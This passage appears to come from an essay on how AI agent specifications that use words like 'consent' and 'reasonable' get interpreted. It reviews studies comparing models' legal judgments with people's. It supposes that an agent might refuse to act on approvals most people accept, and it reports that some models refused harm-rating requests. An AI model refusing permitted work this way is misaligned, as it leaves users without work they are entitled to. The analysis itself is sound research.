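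The canonical clause protects the woman better but requires the agent to know what she would have decided. The agent can't see her bank balance or how many other firms she has looked at. A cautious agent would ask about every small change, and OpenAI warns that too many trivial confirmations can teach users to approve everything automatically. The agent would then collect more approvals, but the user would give less thought to each. Most people might still regard these approvals as valid, since Demaree-Cotton and Sommers found that ordinary judgments of consent depend on whether people can make their own decision, not on whether they exercise that ability. A reviewer on the legal website Jotwell suggests that this helps explain why courts hold people to standard contracts that they could have read but plainly didn't, but adds that such findings have no direct implications for what the law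 should be.

The result could also depend on whether readers follow the clause's text or its purpose. The approval requirement is presumably meant to protect users from expenses they don't want. Under the ordinary clause, paying $520 satisfies the text but defeats that purpose, as in the case of the chainsaw in the park. Readers will therefore clear the agent only if they follow the text over the purpose. An author who wants the agent to stop should say so in the clause.

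OpenAI's scope of autonomy avoids much of the difficulty. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before booking anything. If the woman had agreed to a limit of $350 for the van, the agent would have to ask her again before agreeing to $520, whatever anyone means by "consent". But the meaning of "consent" would matter again if somebody had misled her about the limit itself. For example, she might have authorised $600 only because the agent told her, wrongly, that no firm charges less.

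A better clause for this situation would leave out the word "consent". It could require the agent to compare the final total with the price it gave the user and, if the total is higher by more than a margin the user has accepted, to state the new total and wait for a reply. People on either side of the argument about deception could accept the justification, which is that asking takes seconds while $220 may be hard to recover. The clause works less well when a delay could lose the booking. If the woman is asleep and this is the last van available on Saturday, the new clause may leave her without a van, whereas the ordinary one would get her an overpriced one. She could avoid this by setting a higher limit in advance for urgent bookings.

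None of Sommers's stories has an honest party acting on someone else's lie, so the public's view of consent may not transfer to this case. A researcher could vary whether the false price came from the firm or from the agent, then ask participants whether the woman consented to the booking and whether the agent should have paid without asking her again. If most people answered yes to the first question and no to the second, a model that treated consent in their sense as permission would pay without asking her again, which they think it shouldn't do.

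## Whether a language model already has the ordinary concept

An author could skip such clauses, write only that an agent needs the user's "consent", and rely on the model to apply the word as people do. Askell and colleagues do something like this when they expect Claude to use human concepts by default.

Kevin Newsom, an American federal judge, made a similar argument in 2024. An insurance dispute depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline in a back yard counted as "landscaping", and Newsom asked chatbots the question. He thought models could predict how ordinary people use a word because they learn from novels, dissertations, gossip and comment threads. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, reply that people also write *about* words, in dictionaries, textbooks and online arguments, and that a model may repeat this commentary instead of following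 actual usage. A researcher therefore learns more by giving a model cases to judge than by asking it for a definition, as is also true with human participants.

### Simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers a survey in place of a person, often while playing a character. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used simulated respondents to repeat three experiments on legal concepts and collected about 10,000 judgments from eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1.

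Each character has a written description. Mary Alvarez, for example, is a 61-year-old homeowner with a high-school education who leans Democrat, and the model has to answer with her knowledge and values. Every answer comes from a new session with no memory of earlier ones. For the experiment on consent, Arbel assigned each character at random to one version of the story, because a model that could compare both versions might work out what the researcher was looking for and supply it. Arbel looks mainly at the difference in ratings between versions, because a model's rating of 6 may not mean the same as a person's.

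The first human experiment was Jaeger's, on negligence. The second was Sommers's, which used a story about a shop that lies to a customer, Steve, about either his reward points (a material lie) or the toy he is buying (an essential lie).

| Change to the story | Judgment | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most companies take the precaution, instead of few | Negligence, on a 21-point scale | 5.0 | 9.7 |
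| The precaution is worth its cost | Negligence, on a 21-point scale | 1.1 (not significant) | 4.4 |
| The lie is about the points, instead of the toy | Consent, from 1 to 7 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| The lie is about the points, instead of the toy | How much the lie mattered to Steve, from 1 to 7 | 0.85 | 1.4 |

All four effects had the same direction in models as in people. Common practice also affected negligence judgments more than cost did, although legal textbooks emphasise cost. Only in Gemini 2.5 Pro did cost have the larger effect.

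The sizes of the effects are much less accurate. Common practice had almost twice the effect on models that it had on people, and cost had four times the effect, but the type of lie had only a third of the effect on consent. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying which factors matter than how much each one matters. No single correction would fix this, because halving every effect would bring the effect of common practice closer to the human result but move the effect of the type of lie further from it. A developer can't just pick the most accurate model either, because Mistral Medium came closest to people on negligence and Grok-4-Fast came closest on consent.

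Arbel offers two explanations for the large effect of cost. Models may have absorbed the textbooks' emphasis on cost, or Jaeger's 99 participants may have been too few to reveal a real effect. The small sample can't explain the whole gap, since the 95% confidence interval for Jaeger's participants ends at about 2.6 points.

### What the models made of Steve's consent

The models resemble people more in how their ratings differ between versions than in the ratings themselves. People rated Steve's consent at 4.7 out of 7 when the shop lied about the points and 3.7 when it lied about the toy. The models' averages were 2.4 and 2.1. These are in the same order as people's ratings, but both are near the bottom of the scale, where someone who held the canonical view would put them.

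Arbel suggests that safety training may make models reluctant to say that someone consented, but the experiment can't test this. A general tendency to answer "no" could also contribute. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a study in which models answered "no" more often than "yes" to moral dilemmas, even when the situations were logically identical.

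Seven of the eight models rated consent higher after the lie about points, so the ranking is fairly consistent. If each model were equally likely to rate it higher or lower, at least seven would rate it higher only 3.5% of the time. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so these aren't eight independent tests.

Arbel takes the ranking as evidence that models learned from ordinary talk and not from legal doctrine, which Arbel identifies with the canonical view. But legal doctrine varies, and a model could have learned the ranking from law books. The old distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement produces the same ranking as Sommers's participants did, and so does a summary of American tort law that Arbel cites, which singles out lies about the "essential character" of an act.

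The model could also have learned this from Sommers, who published the story and the results in 2020. Separate sessions don't remove this problem, because a model that sees only one version can still recall how people judged it. Arbel accepts that some leakage is possible. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) illustrates how agreement on published stories can be misleading. GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios from earlier studies had correlated with people's at 0.95, but models matched people much less well after small wording changes that altered a scenario's meaning. The models in that test are now old, but a researcher could check newer ones by giving people and models new stories with the same structure as Sommers's, perhaps about a man who buys a lamp for the loyalty stamps.

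The third experiment repeated a 2020 study by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers. A firm tells a customer that there are no fees, but the small print allows it to charge $2.99 for every payment. All eight models rated the chance that a court would enforce the fee highest, the customer's consent lower, and the fee's fairness lowest. Laypeople and people trained at elite law schools had both produced this order, so it can't show whose concept the models apply. Laypeople saw more consent than the legally trained group, and the models' average consent rating fell about midway between the two.

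### Twenty-six models and 500 people

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, also compared models with people, using judgments of reasonable amounts. They asked 500 people 25 questions, 13 of them from Tobia's original survey. About half of the people gave reasonable amounts, and the rest gave ideal ones. Twenty-six models from six developers answered each question 20 times, giving only reasonable amounts.

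Patel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers were broadly similar to people's, and hard to tell apart from them on questions such as how long a building project may overrun. They also found some large differences.

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before deportation | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
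| Months an employer may stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues see a tendency to favour the government and corporations. The answers may instead reflect legal rules, since the models were instructed to give a "legally reasonable quantity". American law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order. When asked how much notice a landlord should give, the models almost always answered 24 hours, the minimum in several states. Either way, the models' answers to these questions differ from the ordinary ones.

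The spread of answers also differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers were more uniform. Answers about detaining immigrants, for example, were an exception and varied far more among models than among people.

The models' answers across all 25 questions were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with a university degree. Cohen's *d* ranged from 0.10 for gender to 0.25 for education. Even for education, if we drew one comparison at random from each group, the graduates' answers would be closer to the models' only about 57% of the time. The differences are highly statistically significant, but the test counted thousands of simulated comparisons built from the answers of about 250 people. Patel and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

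The design favours quick answers. Patel and colleagues told the models to give one number without any reasoning, and the questions supplied no context. A model allowed to reason might have replied that a landlord needs to give less notice when a pipe has burst. The human participants had little time for such reasoning either, taking under seven minutes on average for the whole survey. The results therefore show the models' immediate answers, which may differ from the numbers they would use after working through a user's problem.

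### Small changes of wording

Purushothama and colleagues tested whether models give the same verdict when a question is rephrased. They asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes like the one about the trampoline, phrasing each question in nine ways, for example by reversing the order of "yes or no" or asking whether the person was *not* covered. In all but nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, at least one phrasing reversed the verdict.

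This result makes models look less stable than they are. One phrasing requires the reader to say whether they disagree that someone is not covered, which would confuse many people too. The researchers also deliberately chose models with little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. GPT-4 was the main exception, and its verdict was the same for at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

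GPT-4 also came closest to people. With the simplest phrasing and the best possible cut-off, its answers predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of disputes, whereas always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. One of its misses involved an artist who fills a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures. The tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4's answers strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people said she was covered. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so the error rate is probably out of date. Specification writers can still use the method by rephrasing an instruction in several ways and checking whether a model's behaviour stays the same.

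### Models' ratings of harm

Nobody appears to have repeated the consent experiment on models released in 2026, but there is newer evidence about harm. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models and a group of people rated how harmful stereotypes were. The models' average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.64, a higher correlation than any single model's ratings had. The models also agreed with one another more than the people did. The standard deviation of the ratings for a stereotype averaged 0.61 among models and 1.00 among people.

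Google's Gemini and Gemma models gave lower harm ratings than people did for nearly every kind of attribute, while several OpenAI models gave ratings close to people's or slightly higher. If two developers used the same sentence about "harmful" content in their specifications, their models might apply it to different content.

Models built to judge harm may match the ordinary concept less closely than general models do. Li and colleagues also tested WildGuard, a filter trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Its estimates of people's ratings were off by 36 points on average, not much better than random guessing and about ten points worse than GPT-4.1 with the same information. WildGuard may have learned a cruder concept from its yes-or-no labels, but its poor estimates may instead be due to its small size.

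### What a bare word brings into a specification

Arbel didn't give the models a specification to follow, so any conclusion about how they would read one is an inference. The most relevant result is from a second run without characters, where the models answered as assistants, as they usually do. Seven of the eight again rated consent higher after the lie about points. An author who writes "consent" without explanation should therefore expect a model to treat lies about side matters as less serious than lies about the act itself.

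Some authors will reject that part of the ordinary concept. An author who thinks the vegetarian never validly consented to the soup with meat stock can't convey this with the word "consent" alone, because she did agree to soup and the lie was about an ingredient.

The models' low ratings suggest a different risk. If models apply "consent" more strictly than the public does, an agent may refuse to act on approvals that most people would accept. It would then combine the public's ranking of lies with a threshold closer to the lawyers', a mixture that nobody chose. The agent's understanding of "reasonable" may also be a mixture. Common practice affected the models even more than it affected people, so an agent told to take "reasonable" precautions in a careless industry may be as careless as the industry is. An author who wants more care than is usual should say so in the specification.

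A developer could test this with the removal van that costs $520 instead of $300. One group of sessions would receive an instruction that mentions only "consent", a second would receive the canonical clause, and a third the clause based on the ordinary concept. The developer would count how often the agent pays without asking again. If the word alone produces nearly the same behaviour as one of the clauses across many such cases, the developer knows roughly which concept the model applies. The developer would need to repeat the test for every new model, since it may interpret the same specification differently.

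### Trying out vignettes on models

Simulated respondents cost little, so researchers can use them to find flaws in a vignette before paying people to read it. For example, a researcher could have given Sommers's bunion story to a model in a few hundred sessions, with and without the words "against her wishes", and cut the words if they changed the consent ratings. Models are suited to this job because their ratings usually change with the features that affect people's judgments.

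Simulated answers are a poor guide to how many people a study needs. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' moral and legal reasoning* found that models tend to exaggerate effects that exist in people, partly because their answers vary less. In the invented example of the fast, the lie made a difference of 20 points and the standard deviation was 30, so *d* was about 0.67. If simulated answers had the same difference but a standard deviation of 10, *d* would be 2. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/*d*² participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which is 36 for the true effect and four for the simulated one. A researcher who relied on the simulation would therefore recruit too few people to detect the true effect reliably.

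Simulated respondents also can't show how much people disagree. Sommers's participants were deeply divided over the man who lied about having HIV, but models' answers tend to cluster, so a simulated survey could hide such a division. Assigning the models personas helps only a little, because personas differ in traits such as age, politics and education, which explained little of the variation in Li and colleagues' data. A person's earlier ratings predict their answers better, but a researcher can get those ratings only by asking that person.

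In the same study, Claude Opus 4 refused about 15% of requests to predict ratings of harm, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about 11%. If refusals are most common for the most disturbing requests, a simulated survey about sexual consent could lose many of its hardest cases.
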